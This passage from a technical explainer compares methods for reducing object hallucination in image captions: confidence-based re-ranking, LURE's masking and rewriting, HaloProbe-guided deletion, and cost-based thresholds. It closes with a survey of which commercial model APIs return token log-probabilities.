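| OFA-Large | 2.79% | 1.81% | 1.74% | 93% |
| OFA-Base | 3.78% | 2.47% | 2.05% | 76% |
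| OFA-Tiny | 11.01% | 9.87% | 8.79% | 51% |

The paper's headline result, a 30% relative cut in hallucination, comes from a separate test with five candidate captions per image. In that test, learned confidence lowered OFA-Large's share of hallucinated objects from 2.0% to 1.4%. Raw confidence was not tested there, so we can't tell how much of the 30% it would have achieved alone. In the test with 25 candidates, raw confidence lowered the share from 1.78% to 1.24%, a 30% cut, and learned confidence, which needs an extra network, lowered it to 1.17%, a 34% cut.

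The extra network also needs captioned images that the captioning model has not trained on. When the researchers instead added those images to OFA-Large's training data, re-ranking with raw confidence reduced the share of captions with a hallucination to 1.49%, compared with 1.74% for learned confidence. The images were therefore more useful for training the captioning model than for training the extra network.

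Most of the rejections were false alarms. The learned confidence method replaced OFA-Large's top caption for 5,401 of the 20,252 test images, but only 6.8% of the replaced captions contained a hallucination, as measured by CHAIR. The false alarms did little damage because the replacement was usually another good caption. The method corrected 252 captions and introduced a hallucination into 38. CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, fell only from 144.4 to 141.8. Some replacements were just vaguer, such as "vehicle" instead of "car".

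This approach suits short captions. With detailed descriptions, every candidate could contain an object below the confidence threshold, and the program would then use the original caption.

### Masking and rewriting

LURE, the correction method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, edits a description instead of replacing it. It puts the placeholder "[IDK]" in place of any object that meets either of these conditions:

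- −log p ≥ γ, so the model wrote the object with low confidence
- position ≥ η × length of the description, so the object comes late

A second vision-language model, the revisor, then receives the image and the masked description and writes a new version. It can replace each masked object with a better one or leave it out.

In one of the paper's examples, MiniGPT-4 describes people around a table and mentions a window that isn't in the image. The word "window" had a probability of 0.15, slightly below the 0.17 for "book", and an NLL of 1.90 nats, so any threshold γ below 1.90 would have masked it.

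To train the revisor, the researchers took 5,000 images with accurate descriptions and had GPT-3.5 add two false objects to each description. One was an object that often appears in such scenes, and the other was one MiniGPT-4 had been unsure about when describing the same image. The researchers then masked uncertain objects and those mentioned late in the description, and the revisor learned to recover the accurate version. Training took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

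LURE reduced hallucinations for all six models in the comparison. The share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 26.8% to 19.7% for MiniGPT-4, from 54.0% to 27.1% for LLaVA and from 71.2% to 18.8% for mPLUG-Owl. The number of hallucinated objects fell by 41% to 69%, while the number of correct objects fell by only 0.7% to 2.7%.

Some of this improvement may not come from the masks. The revisor was a fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, which hallucinated less than the other five models even before LURE. Having it rewrite their descriptions might have helped no matter which words were masked.

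The researchers also trained and ran the revisor without each of LURE's three factors in turn, using MiniGPT-4's descriptions. Co-occurrence affects only the training data, through the objects that GPT-3.5 adds.

| Version | Descriptions with a hallucination | Objects hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| original descriptions | 26.8% | 7.3% |
| LURE without co-occurrence | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| LURE without uncertainty | 21.2% | 5.4% |
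| LURE without position | 22.3% | 5.8% |
| full LURE | 19.7% | 4.9% |

LURE still achieved 79% of its full reduction by either measure without uncertainty, and 63% without position. Confidence helped, but less than position did. These differences are small and come from one model. The ablation also has no version that masks objects at random, so it can't show how much better it is to mask the doubtful ones instead.

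### Deleting flagged objects

Zohrabi and colleagues tested deletion on newer models. Their detector, HaloProbe, classifies each object in a finished caption, and a program puts a dollar sign in front of those HaloProbe classifies as hallucinated. GPT-5 then removes the marked objects, with instructions to repair the grammar and change nothing else. The prompt contains the caption but not the image, so HaloProbe alone determines which objects to remove.

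The table shows results on 500 COCO images. F1 combines precision (the share of mentioned objects that are in the image) with recall (the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions).

| Model and decoding | Captions with a hallucination | Objects hallucinated | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, greedy | 51.6% → 17.6% | 15.2% → 5.2% | 75.1% → 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, nucleus | 53.0% → 15.6% | 15.2% → 4.2% | 74.2% → 75.4% |
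| Qwen3-VL, greedy | 24.8% → 12.2% | 8.0% → 4.3% | 74.6% → 74.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, nucleus | 25.2% → 14.4% | 8.4% → 4.7% | 74.4% → 74.5% |

Deleting hallucinated objects raises precision, so a stable F1 suggests that recall fell because the captions also lost real objects. If precision is roughly 1 − CHAIR_i, the greedy results imply that recall fell from about 67% to 62% on LLaVA-1.5 and from about 63% to 61% on Qwen3-VL. That is a loss of about one real object in thirteen for LLaVA-1.5 and about one in forty for Qwen3-VL.

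Deletion can also leave part of an error behind. In LLaVA-1.5's caption about the cake, GPT-5 removed the bowl, the cup and the spoon but kept the phrase that had introduced them, "several other items". CHAIR no longer detects a hallucination in that sentence, although the phrase referred to objects that HaloProbe had rejected.

HaloProbe's flags rely mostly on attention and position, and confidence added little in the detection tests. For deletion, the researchers tested versions of the detector that lacked some of the other inputs, again on LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding. After editing, 17.6% of captions still had a hallucination with the full detector, 20.0% without attention, and 37.4% without position and repetition. The researchers give no F1 for the reduced versions, so a low rate could also mean that a version deleted more real objects. These tests provide little evidence about how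 well deletion would work with NLL or entropy alone.

The researchers also used HaloProbe to choose between captions as the model writes them. At each step, the model writes five continuations of up to 20 tokens, and the program keeps the one with the fewest hallucinated objects by HaloProbe's estimate, with a small bonus for real ones. Choosing in short steps removes the need to find a whole paragraph without a doubtful object. Compared with ordinary beam search, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 52.0% to 25.2% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 25.8% to 15.6% on Qwen3-VL. F1 rose by 1.5 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.3 points on Qwen3-VL. The drawback is that the model has to write five continuations at every step.

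### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an object is hallucinated, given its score. Keeping the object has an expected cost of p × C_keep, where C_keep is the cost of leaving a hallucinated object in the caption. Deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_delete, where C_delete is the cost of losing a real object. Deletion is the better choice when

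p > C_delete ÷ (C_delete + C_keep)

If deleting a real object is as bad as leaving in a hallucinated one, the program should delete an object when it is more likely hallucinated than real. If leaving in a hallucinated object is four times as bad, the program should delete any object with more than a 20% chance of being hallucinated.

NLL and entropy need to be converted into a probability of hallucination, p. One way is to group objects with similar scores in CHAIR-labelled captions and calculate the hallucinated share of each group. The labelled captions should come from the same model and similar images. For Gemma 4, a conversion based on COCO would make p much too low on Objects365, where the hallucinated share was nearly three times as high.

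The table applies the rule to the earlier example of 1,000 object mentions, 210 of them hallucinated, with an AUROC of 72% and scores that follow bell curves. The saving is how much the rule reduces total cost compared with deleting nothing.

| C_keep ÷ C_delete | Delete when p is above | Hallucinated objects deleted | Real objects deleted | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 24 | 17 | 3% |
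| 2 | 33% | 76 | 94 | 14% |
| 4 | 20% | 144 | 291 | 34% |

If deleting a real object is as bad as keeping a hallucinated one, deleting objects by entropy barely helps. If deleting a real object is worse, the program should delete almost nothing. A detector with HaloProbe's AUROC of 93.5% would do far better on the same mix of objects. With both mistakes weighted equally, it would delete 142 hallucinated objects and 36 real ones, which halves the total number of mistakes.

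The right ratio depends on the reader and the action. Petryk and colleagues cite research in which some visually impaired users preferred a correct caption to extra detail that might be wrong, which is a reason to set C_keep high. Swapping in another good caption or adding "possibly" does less harm than deleting a real object, so the program can make those changes on weaker evidence.

A fixed precision target, such as the 99% used for OFA, avoids the need to quantify how bad each kind of error is, but it doesn't transfer well between models. OFA could meet it because nearly all the objects it mentioned were real, whereas only 79% are real in the example above. By the same bell-curve calculation, a threshold strict enough for 99% precision there would accept fewer than one real object in a thousand.

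### Which commercial models return log-probabilities?

None of the confidence scores can be computed from a caption's text alone, because they require the model's token probabilities. Open models give access to the whole distribution, but many commercial models return only a few of these probabilities or none.

Developers can call Claude models through an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty. The page covers all Claude models but not Anthropic's own Messages API.

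According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, support for parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes the error that GPT-5 models return, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A developer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, did get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off, but not when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. These reports don't establish whether the GPT-6.2 models that OpenAI now recommends return log-probabilities.

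Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform would return log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Later models seem to have lost the feature. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported an error saying that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support log-probabilities, and one found that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too. These are users' reports, and they do not cover Gemini 4.

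Developers who want to use confidence scores with GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 should first send a test request with the same reasoning and format settings as their application.

Even a model that returns log-probabilities may return them only for the top few tokens, which is enough to compute NLL but not exact entropy. In the backpack example, the probability outside the top four tokens adds 0.69 nats to the entropy, but would add only 0.23 if it all belonged to one token.

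When a commercial model doesn't return token probabilities, a developer can run the image and caption through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead. Petryk and colleagues used OFA this way to judge human-written captions. Scores from this method measure how well the caption fits the open model's predictions, so they can't show where the commercial model was unsure.
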